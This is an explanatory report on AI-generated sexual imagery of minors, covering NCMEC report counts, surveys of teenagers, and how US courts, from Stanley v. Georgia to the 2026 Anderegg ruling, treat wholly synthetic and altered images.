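# AI-generated sexual imagery of minors: how courts, legislatures and schools have responded

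## The images, their makers and the basic terms

AI-generated sexual imagery of minors means sexual pictures or videos of people under 18 made or altered with generative AI, software that produces new images, video, audio or text on request. Some show children who have never existed, and others are fake nude photographs of real pupils made by their classmates. Courts, legislatures and schools have faced large numbers of both only since about 2023, and most of the laws they started with were written when making such a picture meant photographing a real child.

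*Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (August 2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), describes two American cases that show how much the images and their makers can vary. In *United States v. Anderegg*, federal prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images. They allege that he used an image generator to make thousands of sexually explicit pictures of fictional children and sent several of them to a real minor over Instagram. In New Jersey, a girl suing as Jane Doe alleges that classmates took photographs she had posted of herself at 14 and put them through ClothOff, an app that "undresses" the person in a picture. She was 16 when she sued the app's developer in late 2025.

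US courts place sexual images of children outside the protection of free speech chiefly because making them harms a real child. That reason fits the New Jersey pictures much better than the Wisconsin ones, for which no child posed and which show no identifiable real child. As a real person, Jane Doe can also complain to her school, ask a website to delete the picture and sue, but nobody can do this for an invented child. The Wisconsin defendant is an adult in a federal criminal court, while Doe says fellow pupils faked her pictures.

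### Terms

Most people who work on the subject now prefer the term "child sexual abuse material", or CSAM, to "child pornography", the phrase in US statutes. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey report by a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, uses the standard American definition: a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that involves someone under 18. The law defines "sexually explicit conduct" as a list of acts and displays, and a picture of a naked child does not automatically qualify. Outside the courts, people use CSAM more loosely. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), a statement by the United Nations children's agency, applies the term to every sexualized image of a child generated or manipulated with AI. A figure for "AI CSAM" may therefore include pictures that a US prosecutor could not charge as child pornography.

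A wholly synthetic image, which judges often call "virtual", shows a minor who does not exist. An altered image, which judges call "morphed", starts from a picture of a real, identifiable child. Survey researchers and journalists more often say "deepfake", which covers any realistic fake of a real person, adult or child, clothed or not. A nudify app is a program or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, so a nude it makes from a child's photograph is an altered image.

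Most reports of such material in the United States go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that has run the CyberTipline reporting service since 1998. Federal law requires US companies to report suspected CSAM they become aware of on their services, and the public can also report it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the service received 21.3 million reports that year, covering every kind of child sexual exploitation. All but about 170,000 came from companies, and five companies sent more than three quarters of them. NCMEC's staff label the files and make the reports available to police in the United States and abroad. They also keep a list of hashes, short codes computed from confirmed files, which companies use to find further copies without anyone having to look at the picture again. A newly generated image has no code on the list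 until someone finds and reports it.

Dividing the makers into lone adults and schoolboys with an app leaves out a good deal. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page describes offenders who alter old abuse images of known victims to make new ones, and others who fake a nude of a child who has refused to send a real one, then use it as blackmail. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

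### What the CyberTipline counts

NCMEC began tracking reports that involve generative AI in January 2023. It counted 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024. Its published figures for 2025 differ widely. In September 2025, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gave 440,419 for January to June, up from 6,835 in the same months of 2024. The annual report then put the whole year at 1.5 million. NCMEC's page on generative AI now gives "more than 400,000" for the whole year, which is close to the earlier figure for the first six months alone.

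Nearly all of the gap comes from Amazon AI Services, which sent more than 1.1 million reports of possible CSAM in data for training AI models. None of these reports included information on an offender or a victim that police could act on. The restated total appears to leave them out, while the half-year count almost certainly included many of them. The increase from 67,000 to 1.5 million is therefore mostly a result of Amazon's scans and doesn't show a twentyfold rise in abuse. On the restated figure, the increase is about sixfold.

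The remaining 400,000 reports are also mixed. More than 200,000 have some link to AI but too little detail to show what part it played, up from 133,000 when NCMEC published its breakdown in April 2026. About 12,000 more also concern training data. The reports most directly relevant to offenders are the 182,000 about people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM. About 145,000 of these concern users who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool without any text instruction, about 30,000 concern attempts to generate an image from an uploaded file and a written request, and only about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI images. Four in five of the 182,000 therefore involve abuse material that already existed, and these reports do not establish that the AI tool produced a new image.

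Counts of files and victims are far lower. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classed 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies sent 61.8 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. Companies flagged just over 11,000 files as AI-generated in those three years, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023. The true number of AI files could be well above 158,000, since staff can count only those they recognize as AI-generated.

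A CyberTipline report is a notice that someone has seen something, and it can contain one file or many. Fewer than half of the images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. The number of reports changes when a company starts scanning or reports more carefully, regardless of what offenders are doing. The figure is also worldwide. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, and only 9% resolved to the United States. Images that no company sees are not counted. NAAG points out that a person who runs a downloaded model at home uses no company's servers, so no platform can notice and report the result.

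### What young people say

Surveys are more relevant to the school cases because researchers ask young people directly. Besides Thorn and UNICEF, two American nonprofits have published recent figures. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), from Common Sense Media, which studies children and media, is the newest. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which works on digital rights, covers deepfakes as part of a survey on AI in schools.

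| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20, US, online, Sept.–Oct. 2024 | Whether, as far as they knew, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you" | 6% yes |
| Thorn | Same | Whether they personally knew someone who, while under 18, was the target of a deepfake nude | 13% yes |
| Thorn | Same | "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" | 2% yes |
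| Common Sense Media | 1,314 people aged 13–17, US, online, Nov.–Dec. 2025 | "Have you or someone you know ever created AI-generated nudes or sexual content?" | 8% had; 13% knew someone who had |
| Laird and colleagues | 1,030 pupils in grades 9–12, US, published Oct. 2025 | Whether they had heard, in the 2024–25 school year, of a deepfake intimate image, shared without consent, of someone associated with their school | 12% yes |
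| UNICEF | One child aged 12–17 and one parent per household, 11 countries, published Feb. 2026 | Whether someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year | An estimated 1.2 million children or more; up to 1 in 25 in some countries |

Two of the surveys roughly agree on how many American teenagers have been depicted in AI-generated sexual images. Thorn found 6%, both among teenagers and in its whole sample. Common Sense Media asked only the 44% of its sample who had seen AI-generated sexual content whether any of it showed themselves, and 11% of them said yes, or about 5% of all the teenagers surveyed. Both figures could be too low, because victims may never learn of the images or may not want to mention them. In Thorn's data, boys of 13 and 14 reported being depicted more often than girls of the same age (10% against 4%), which is puzzling because three quarters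 of the people who admitted making such images said they had made them of females. The 10% represents about 15 boys, and Thorn calls for more research on the finding.

Surveys disagree on how many teenagers have made such images, probably mostly because they asked different questions. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 1% told Thorn that they had made a deepfake nude of someone else, while 8% told Common Sense Media that they had made AI-generated nudes or sexual content. The surveys were a year apart, and the tools spread in that time. But Common Sense Media's question also covered pictures of oneself, invented characters and people in merely suggestive clothing or poses. Of those who had made such content or knew someone who had, 51% said that it showed fictional characters. The 8% is therefore not the share of teenagers who have faked a nude of a classmate. Thorn's question is closer to measuring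 that, but only 24 people, 2% of its full sample, said that they had made a deepfake nude. Of those, 36%, or about nine, said that they had depicted a minor. Nine people admitting to what may be a crime are too few to support a national estimate.

Questions about what pupils know or have heard produce larger but less informative numbers. CDT's 12% is not the share of pupils victimised or the share of schools affected, because one picture in a school of a thousand can lead hundreds of pupils to answer yes. "Someone associated with the school" can also be a teacher. The figure had been 15% a year earlier, in CDT's *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024), which covered 1,316 pupils. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce a fall almost as large. Hearsay also becomes more definite as people repeat it. In a 2023 survey of 1,040 minors aged 9 to 17, Thorn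 found that 11% believed friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. Common Sense Media's report restates this as one in ten who personally knew someone who had done so.

The surveys also differ in how they recruited respondents. Common Sense Media used opt-in online panels, and parents gave consent before handing their own device to their teenager. Its stated margin of error, 2.7 points either way, accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for how families who join such panels differ from others, or for how using a parent's device affects what teenagers will admit. UNICEF and its partners, the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organization INTERPOL, used nationally representative household surveys, which is a stronger design. In their statement, they say 1.2 million children "disclosed" the abuse, but they projected that total from samples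 to the populations of the eleven countries surveyed, so it can't be applied to other countries.

### Who acts on an image

In the fall of 2025, AI-generated nudes of pupils spread through a Louisiana middle school. Authorities charged two boys, but by then the school had expelled one of the victims for starting a fight, according to PBS's *AP report* (2026). Several institutions can act on one such picture, often without waiting for each other. Police and prosecutors decide whether making, keeping or sharing it is a crime. The school has to protect the pupil in the picture and discipline whoever spread it. If the maker is a minor, the case usually goes to a juvenile court. Platforms take copies down, and civil courts hear claims for damages against the maker or the company behind the app. Regulators enforce the duties that legislatures have placed on platforms and AI model developers.

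## Images of children who do not exist

On August 25, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that a Wisconsin defendant had a constitutional right to keep obscene images of invented children in his own home. He can still stand trial on the other charges. The ruling rests on Supreme Court decisions going back to 1969 that gave special weight to whether the material stayed in the home and whether a real child was harmed in making it.

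The US Supreme Court treats pictures and films as speech protected by the First Amendment, except for a few categories that include obscenity and child pornography made with real children. Prosecutors who cannot show that an image involves a real child have to prove obscenity, which is harder, and they generally cannot prosecute someone for merely possessing obscene material at home.

### Obscenity and the home

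Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets a three-part test. The average person, applying local community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex. The work must show sexual conduct that the law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way. And it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Jurors apply the test to one work at a time, so two juries can disagree about similar pictures. A picture can also be sexual and disturbing without being obscene.

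Four years before *Miller*, the Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state's power over obscenity "simply does not extend to mere possession by the individual" at home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and Georgia had convicted him of possessing them. The Court reversed the conviction, rejecting Georgia's argument that it could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity.

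In the early 1970s, the Court refused to extend the right recognized in *Stanley*. A person may keep an obscene film at home but has no right to buy it, import it for private use or carry it across state lines.

### Why real children changed the rule

The defendant in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) had sold an undercover officer two films of boys engaged in sexual conduct. New York's highest court threw out his conviction because the state law also covered material that was not obscene. The Supreme Court reinstated it and made child pornography a separate category, which states can ban even when it is not obscene under the *Miller* test.

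The justices relied mainly on how the films were made. Making them involves abusing a child, the film is a permanent record of that abuse, and each new copy adds to the harm. Sales also give people a financial motive to make more. The justices weighed these harms against the value of such material, which they thought "exceedingly modest". Most of this reasoning depends on a real child having been filmed.

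*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to criminalize possessing child pornography made with real children, even at home. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in a man's house, and he invoked *Stanley v. Georgia*. The Court answered that Georgia had tried to control what a man thought, while Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures by destroying the market for them. The Court also mentioned evidence that offenders show such pictures to other children to draw them into sexual activity.

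### The 2002 decision on virtual images

Congress addressed computer-made images in the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996, which extended the federal ban to any picture that "is, or appears to be," of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The ban covered making, distributing and possessing such pictures, whether or not they were obscene.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the ban. The challengers included a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer, according to the O'Connor Institute's page on the case. The government could not defend the law as an obscenity law because it did not follow the *Miller* test. Nor could it rely on *Ferber*, which was based on how the films were made, not on their content. The Court wrote in *Ashcroft* that images made without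 any child taking part are "not intrinsically related to the sexual abuse of children".

The Court also objected to the law's breadth. *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* (2024), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites two of the Court's examples: a Renaissance painting of a scene from mythology, and a Hollywood film in which an adult actor looks under 18. The Act's literal wording covered both. The justices did not rule on the Act's separate ban on altered images of real children, since nobody had challenged it and such images affect those children's interests.

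### Congress's reply and the *Williams* case

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act, signed on April 30, 2003. Three of its provisions matter for synthetic images.

The most important law on these images is 18 U.S.C. 1466A, the federal child obscenity statute. It covers any obscene depiction, "including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The minor need not exist, according to the official text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site. Under subsection (a), a first offense of producing, distributing or receiving such a depiction, or possessing it with intent to distribute, carries five to twenty years in prison. Subsection (b) punishes possession alone and has no five-year minimum for a first offense.

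Each subsection also has a second branch, which covers pictures that appear to show a minor in certain graphic acts and that lack serious value. It omits the rest of the *Miller* test. A federal judge in Iowa held that branch unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008), for much the same reason that the 1996 Act had failed. The obscenity branch is less open to constitutional challenge.

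Congress also rewrote the ban that the Court had struck down, replacing "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" and excluding drawings, cartoons and paintings. The new version still has no obscenity test. It is a defense that no actual minor took part in making the image, but the defendant has to prove it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rewritten ban is constitutional, and applying it to a wholly synthetic image would be hard to reconcile with the 2002 decision.

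In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court upheld the remaining provision, a ban on offering or asking for child pornography, because an offer to enter an illegal transaction has no First Amendment protection. A UNC School of Government commentary on North Carolina's law cites the case as authority for criminalizing solicitation. The crime depends on what the speaker believes the material is, or wants the listener to believe it is. Someone who advertises a synthetic image as a photograph of a real child therefore commits the crime even though no child exists, but someone who offers the same file openly as synthetic does not, unless it is obscene.

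### What the government charged in *Anderegg*

The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported the Instagram messages to the CyberTipline. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and devices. The government alleges that he made the images on his laptop. It concedes that none of the charged images shows an actual child or can be linked to one.

The Justice Department's announcement of Anderegg's arrest, *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* (2024), quotes the deputy attorney general as saying that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". Prosecutors were more cautious in the indictment, charging Anderegg with obscenity offenses, which don't require a real child, rather than child pornography.

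The four counts are producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing them. The appeals court's opinion places all four under section 1466A. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, says the transfer count comes under a different law. This is probably right, because section 1466A has no offense of transferring material to a minor, while the list of federal obscenity crimes on GovInfo has a separate section for that, 1470.

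In February 2025, Chief Judge James Peterson of the federal district court in western Wisconsin dismissed the possession count and kept the other three. The government appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana. A three-judge panel unanimously affirmed the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, with Lee (2026) writing the opinion. Anderegg had brought an as-applied challenge, a claim that the statute is unconstitutional on the facts of his case, so the possession ban remains law.

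### Two attempts to get around *Stanley*

The government first argued that Anderegg's case was different because it was punishing him for using interstate commerce, not just for having pictures at home. Congress can punish only crimes connected to one of its constitutional powers, so section 1466A requires that the image, or materials used to make it, moved between states or countries. The government planned to show at trial that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet.

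The judges accepted that *Stanley* gives no right to ship or import obscene material. But the later cases that narrowed it all involved such movement, whereas the government had conceded at oral argument that the possession count depended only on what Anderegg had at home. They also agreed with Judge Peterson that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines. Nearly every computer has too, so an exception for anything that has crossed state lines would, Judge Peterson wrote, make *Stanley* "a dead letter". Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, had made the same point a year earlier, warning that the commerce element would "swallow" the right.

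The government then argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material showing adults. It cited *Williams*, in which the Supreme Court said that government may not criminalize "the mere possession of obscene material involving adults". The judges thought this argument put too much weight on the words "involving adults". They read the sentence as contrasting obscenity with child pornography made with real children, which is the distinction between *Stanley* and *Osborne*. *Stanley* itself depended on the films being in a private home, not on who appeared in them.

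The "adults only" reading is the better of the two arguments. No one in *Stanley* raised the question of children, real or invented. The justices who wrote the sentence in *Williams* could explain what they meant by it, but an appeals court has less freedom to create a new exception from a phrase.

### Four justifications that failed in 2002

*Stanley* left room for a state to override the right to possess material at home if it had a compelling reason, and in *Osborne* the Court found one. In this case the government argued that protecting real children was also a compelling reason, and gave four explanations of how a ban on possession would protect them. The judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002.

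Offenders may groom children by showing them synthetic images to persuade them to take part in sexual acts. The judges agreed that offenders do this with obscene images, and thought realistic ones might be more dangerous than the cartoons the Supreme Court had in mind in 2002. But the Supreme Court had held that the government may not keep speech from adults just because some of them might show it to a child. The government can also prosecute the act directly, since showing obscene material to a child is itself a crime, and Anderegg is charged with it.

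**Normalizing abuse.** Looking at such images may make sex with children seem acceptable and lead the viewer to commit abuse. In 2002 the Court called the link between the images and any later abuse "remote" and held that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban. It left open that the government might succeed if it could show "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and the exploitation of children. The judges found that the government's 2025 brief repeated the arguments from its brief in the earlier case, with no new support.

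The Court found implausible the argument that banning synthetic images would reduce demand for real abuse material. It reasoned that if buyers treated the two as interchangeable, synthetic images would drive out real ones, since few producers would risk prison for abusing a child when they could use a computer. This reasoning works for people who make such material to sell, but less well for someone who abuses a child and records it for himself, or who trades recordings with others, because he is not choosing the cheaper way to supply a customer.

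If real and synthetic images look alike, prosecutors may be unable to prove that a child is real, and police may waste time searching for children who don't exist. The Supreme Court answered in 2002 that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech. The government urged the Seventh Circuit not to follow that decision because of its age. The judges responded by quoting *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the justices wrote that precedents stay in force even when technology has changed dramatically. *Paxton* itself concerned a Texas law on age checks for pornographic websites, which the Court upheld by six votes to three (SCOTUSblog, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*).

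The judges also did their own research on whether viewing leads to abuse, which they summarized in footnote 6. In a 2021 study, the US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offense. In a 2012 report, the commission concluded that most research did not show that viewing child pornography causes people to commit sex offenses when other risk factors are absent. It also mentioned research in which how often offenders rated low-risk used pornography did not predict whether they reoffended. Kevin Williams and colleagues wrote in 2009 that fantasies might encourage the behavior, replay earlier behavior, or share a cause with the behavior, such as sex drive.

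The judges called this evidence inconclusive, and it is weaker still for AI-generated images, which the footnote does not address. The 43.9% figure describes convicted people, so it does not establish how many viewers go on to abuse children or whether viewing came first. To use the opening the Supreme Court left, the government would need research that separates the effect of the images from the traits of the people who seek them out, and it presented none.

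The judges passed rather quickly over one distinction that favored the government. The law struck down in 2002 covered pictures that were not obscene, which had full First Amendment protection. Section 1466A(b)(1) covers only obscene pictures, which lose that protection as soon as someone sends or sells them. The only obstacle to a ban on possessing them is *Stanley*, which the Supreme Court has called a narrow decision. An interest too weak to justify a ban on protected speech could still outweigh a narrow right to keep unprotected material.

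On the other side, *Osborne* is the only case in which the justices found such an interest, and that interest was protecting the children in the photographs. The panel had to follow the Court's reasoning on each justification as well as its result, but the Supreme Court would be free to weigh the justifications again.

### One picture, eight results

If police find an image on a laptop of someone who looks about 12 engaged in what federal law defines as sexually explicit conduct, the legal result depends on facts that an officer may be unable to determine from the image.

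| The picture | Kept at home | Made, sent or received |
|---|---|---|
| Real child, obscene | Crime (*Osborne*) | Crime (*Ferber*) |
| Real child, not obscene | Crime (*Osborne*) | Crime (*Ferber*) |
| No real child, obscene | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*); the Supreme Court has not ruled on this combination | Crime under section 1466A(a) |
| No real child, not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*), but offering it as a real child is a crime (*Williams*) |

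The other two questions matter only when the child is invented. A person who downloads an obscene synthetic image commits a crime by receiving it but then has a right to keep it, at least in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana. Prosecutors can still charge the download if they can prove it, so the ruling mainly helps people when prosecutors can't prove how they got their files.

The law is least settled for images that a person makes and keeps at home. Judge Peterson refused to dismiss the production count because the justices in *Stanley* wrote only about possession, and in the 55 years since, the Supreme Court has never recognized a right to produce obscenity. The Seventh Circuit appeal concerned only the possession count. Making and owning a film were clearly different acts, usually by different people, but someone using an image generator makes a picture and possesses it within seconds. If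 the production charge is valid, *Stanley* protects very little of what people do with these tools at home. Anderegg can raise the issue on appeal if a jury convicts him.

The judges also did not have to decide what counts as the home, because Anderegg's images were allegedly on devices in his house. The opinion does not address files in a cloud account, which are stored on a company's servers, or a phone that police search in the street.

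### The Eighth Circuit and a cartoon

In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, which covers states from Arkansas to North Dakota, left in place Eddie Seaton's conviction for an offense involving a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. The conviction seems at first to conflict with *Anderegg*. In March 2026 his lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case, stressing that the drawing showed "no real or real looking person" (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*).

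The two courts applied different parts of the statute. Seaton was convicted under subsection (a), which covers people who make, distribute or receive obscene images or possess them with intent to distribute. Anderegg won on subsection (b), which covers possession alone, and the government had agreed to rely only on possession. The Seventh Circuit's reasoning does not affect subsection (a). In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit had upheld a conviction for receiving obscene cartoons by computer, and the *Anderegg* judges cited that decision with approval because it concerned the movement of the material.

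The same file can be protected or can mean at least five years in prison, depending on what prosecutors prove about how its owner got it or meant to use it. Seaton's case also shows that section 1466A covers cartoons as well as realistic pictures. Arguments for banning images because they look like photographs do not justify punishing anyone for a cartoon.

### Proving that a child is real

AI development in the past few years has strengthened the argument from difficulty of proof more than the other three justifications. In a child pornography case, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the picture involves a real child. The simplest way is to identify the child, for example through NCMEC's records of known victims or a police officer who has met them. When nobody knows who the child is, the jury can decide by looking at the picture. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), the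 Tenth Circuit held that prosecutors did not need an expert to prove the child was real, because jurors could still tell real images from virtual ones.

In a concurring opinion in *Anderegg*, joined by Judge Kolar but not by Judge Pryor, Judge Lee quoted a legal scholar who calls AI-generated CSAM "virtually indistinguishable" from real CSAM. Police already have trouble telling the two apart. In a Wisconsin case reported by the radio station WTAQ, a detective who looked through thousands of files wrote that some were hard to distinguish from images of "real, unidentified victims". Offenders can also exploit the confusion by making a picture of a real child look computer-generated.

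Two justices had expected this in 2002. Justice O'Connor, who would have upheld much of the ban on virtual images, warned that technology would soon make it nearly impossible to enforce the law against images of real children. Justice Thomas, the only member of the 2002 Court still serving, voted to strike the Act down but thought that the government might one day have a compelling interest in regulating "some narrow category" of lawful speech, if defendants were escaping conviction by claiming that real images were fake.

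Prosecutors may struggle to prove that a child is real when the picture is new and nobody has identified the child. Cases involving known children are unaffected, and much of what companies report to NCMEC consists of repeat copies. If the new pictures are obscene and the defendant made, sent or received them, prosecutors can use section 1466A(a) without having to prove that the child exists. Pfefferkorn predicted in early 2024 that they would turn to this little-used law for that reason, and months later they did so in *Anderegg*.

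That leaves two groups of defendants. The first have obscene, realistic images at home, and prosecutors cannot prove that the child is real or how the files arrived. *Anderegg* protects these defendants if the images are synthetic and may now protect some whose images are real. The second have realistic images that are not obscene, and in these cases prosecutors have always had to prove that the child is real. Defendants in both groups can also claim they believed the images were synthetic. Judge Lee's two opinions mention no prosecution that has failed on any of these grounds, though the government would know of one and have a strong incentive to raise it.

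The burden on investigators is better documented. NCMEC told Congress in 2024 that AI-generated images were adding to the work of police, and it has written that even pictures of invented children "impede identification of real child victims". Time that officers spend looking for a child who doesn't exist is lost whether or not anyone is charged. A possession ban would reduce this burden only to the extent that it reduced the number of synthetic images reaching police. Many arrive through the CyberTipline because someone uploaded or sent them, and sending an obscene image is already a crime.

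### Whether the Supreme Court should change the rule

Judge Lee asked the Supreme Court for more guidance "if an appropriate case should arise". He also raised an argument the government had not made: that demand for AI tools might increase demand for real abuse material to train them on. He said the record was too thin to judge it. Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, have since called on the Court to revisit the law. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the Court could not have imagined such material at this scale in 2002 and should reconsider its reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the justices to clarify the law on both obscenity and child pornography.

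The Court could change the law in a small way or a large one. The small change would be to hold that *Stanley* does not protect the private possession of obscene images of minors, real or invented. This would undo *Anderegg*, leave the 2002 decision standing, and affect only images that are already illegal to send or sell. It would not affect realistic images that are not obscene, and it would apply to cartoons unless the justices limited it to realistic pictures.

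The larger change would be to let the government ban any image that cannot be told from a photograph of a real child, whether or not it is obscene. Congress wrote such a ban in 2003, so the justices would only have to uphold it. The problem is that the defendant must prove the image does not show a real child. The Court pointed out in 2002 that someone who merely possesses a picture may have no way to find out who is in it, or whether they exist. AI makes this harder for recipients, although a person who generated the image may have records showing that it is synthetic. The ban could also cover a film with a young-looking adult actor until someone proved the actor's age.

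Defenders of the present rule reply that better technology has not changed the reason for it. The Court allowed bans on child pornography to protect the children used to make it, and a picture made without a child does not harm one in that way, however real it looks. When the 2002 decision came out, the American Civil Liberties Union's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* quoted one of its lawyers as saying that the 1996 Act punished "the expression of ideas" instead of the abuse of children. Pfefferkorn makes a more practical argument. Anderegg still faces three of his four charges, and she thinks this is enough to punish people who make or share obscene synthetic images without punishing them for merely keeping such images.

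Her point is strong in Anderegg's own case, where the government has the messages he allegedly sent. It is weaker for someone who never sends anything, because the remaining charge is production, and no appeals court has ruled on whether that charge is constitutional for images made and kept at home. The case for the larger change is weak so far, because its supporters have not shown that real offenders are going free. The smaller change would restrict less speech, but it needs a justification that the Court did not reject in 2002, and the government has not yet offered one.

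The government's ordinary 90-day deadline to ask the Supreme Court to review *Anderegg* was November 23, 2026. News coverage and commentary up to early December mention no such petition, nor any request for the Seventh Circuit to rehear the case. A justice can extend the deadline by up to 60 days, so a petition may still come. If it does not, the question could reach the Court from another circuit or from a state, since several states now have possession laws. Defendants are already challenging Wisconsin's, according to *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* (WTAQ and Ramirez, 2026). State judges must follow *Stanley* and the 2002 decision, but not the Seventh Circuit.

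## Images made from a real child's photograph

Lee's opinion in *Anderegg* protects only private possession of images that show no actual child. If viewers can recognize a real child in an image, federal law can treat it as child pornography even though the child never undressed or posed for it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the image is obscene, and most federal appeals courts that have ruled on the question have held that the First Amendment does not protect the maker.

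### The federal definition

Federal law defines three kinds of child pornography in 18 U.S.C. 2256(8). The first requires a real minor to have taken part. The second, dating from 2003, covers pictures "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. The third, in subparagraph (C), covers pictures "created, adapted, or modified" so that an "identifiable minor" appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct.

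An identifiable minor is a person who was under 18 when the picture was made, or whose image as a child was used to make it. The person must also be recognizable as an actual person by their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. Prosecutors do not have to prove who the person is. The definition therefore covers an adult whose childhood photograph was altered, and a child whom jurors can recognize as real but police cannot name.

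The word "created" makes the definition broader than the usual term, "altered image", suggests. An image generator can produce a new picture that closely resembles a particular child without editing any one photograph. If people can recognize the child, that picture appears to qualify, and it doesn't have to look like a real photograph. A defendant charged over a realistic synthetic image may try to prove that no actual minor took part in making it, but Congress did not allow that defense in cases about identifiable minors.

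Receiving or distributing such a picture carries five to twenty years in prison for a first offense. Possessing one has no minimum sentence. A separate offense, created in 2008, covers distributing an altered picture of an identifiable minor or making one in order to distribute it. It carries up to fifteen years with no minimum, so prosecutors have some choice about how severely to charge the same act.

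The Supreme Court has never ruled on this provision. It left the provision alone in 2002 because nobody had challenged it, but remarked that altered images affect actual children and so are closer than wholly synthetic ones to the films in *Ferber*. The remark played no part in deciding the case, so it does not bind lower courts, though they have had to address it. Congress kept the provision's wording when it rewrote the neighboring ban in 2003.

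### Unprotected speech, or speech the government may punish

John Hotaling made sexual images of six girls, using a picture from a computer he was repairing and others that his daughters and their friends had taken. In *US v. Hotaling*, Restani (2011) wrote for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, that the underlying question is whether an image affects the interests of an actual minor. The bodies in Hotaling's pictures belonged to adults, but the girls were the only recognizable people in them, and many of the pictures included the girls' real first names. The girls faced damage to their reputations and the distress of knowing that a trusted adult had exploited them. The court upheld his possession conviction and sentence of six and a half years.

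The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, reached the same result in a civil case against a more sympathetic defendant. Dean Boland, a lawyer, testified as a technology expert for people accused of child pornography offenses. He altered stock photographs of two small girls to show courts that nobody could tell such fakes from real images, and the girls' parents sued him. In a first appeal, in 2011, the court decided only that the law makes no exception for expert witnesses. Sutton (2012), in *Doe v. Boland*, rejected his free speech defense and upheld damages of $150,000 for each girl. Sutton compared the girls' injury to defamation and reasoned that no artist needs an altered image of a real child, since an adult actor or an invented child produces the same effect and harms no one.

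Neither opinion addressed *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty. The government had asked the Court to weigh the low value of such films against the harm they do, but the Court refused to create new categories of unprotected speech by that kind of balancing. It said child pornography was a special case because the market for it was "intrinsically related" to the abuse of the children in it. By that reasoning, it is unclear whether the exception covers an altered image with an adult's body, since nobody abused a child to make it.

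In *United States v. Anderson* (Colloton, 2014), the Eighth Circuit declined to treat an altered picture showing a real child's face as unprotected speech. Jeffrey Anderson had put the face of his eleven-year-old half-sister into a sexual picture of two adults and sent it to her on Facebook. The court distinguished the case from its 2005 *Bach* decision because the altered picture in *Bach* used a real boy's body and so recorded a crime, while Anderson's did not.

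Anderson still lost. The government may punish protected speech if the law passes strict scrutiny, meaning that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Colloton reasoned that an altered image directly harms an identifiable child, unlike the remote harms that the Supreme Court had rejected as a justification in 2002. He concluded that forbidding Anderson to send the picture was the least restrictive way to protect the girl, and the court upheld his ten-year sentence.

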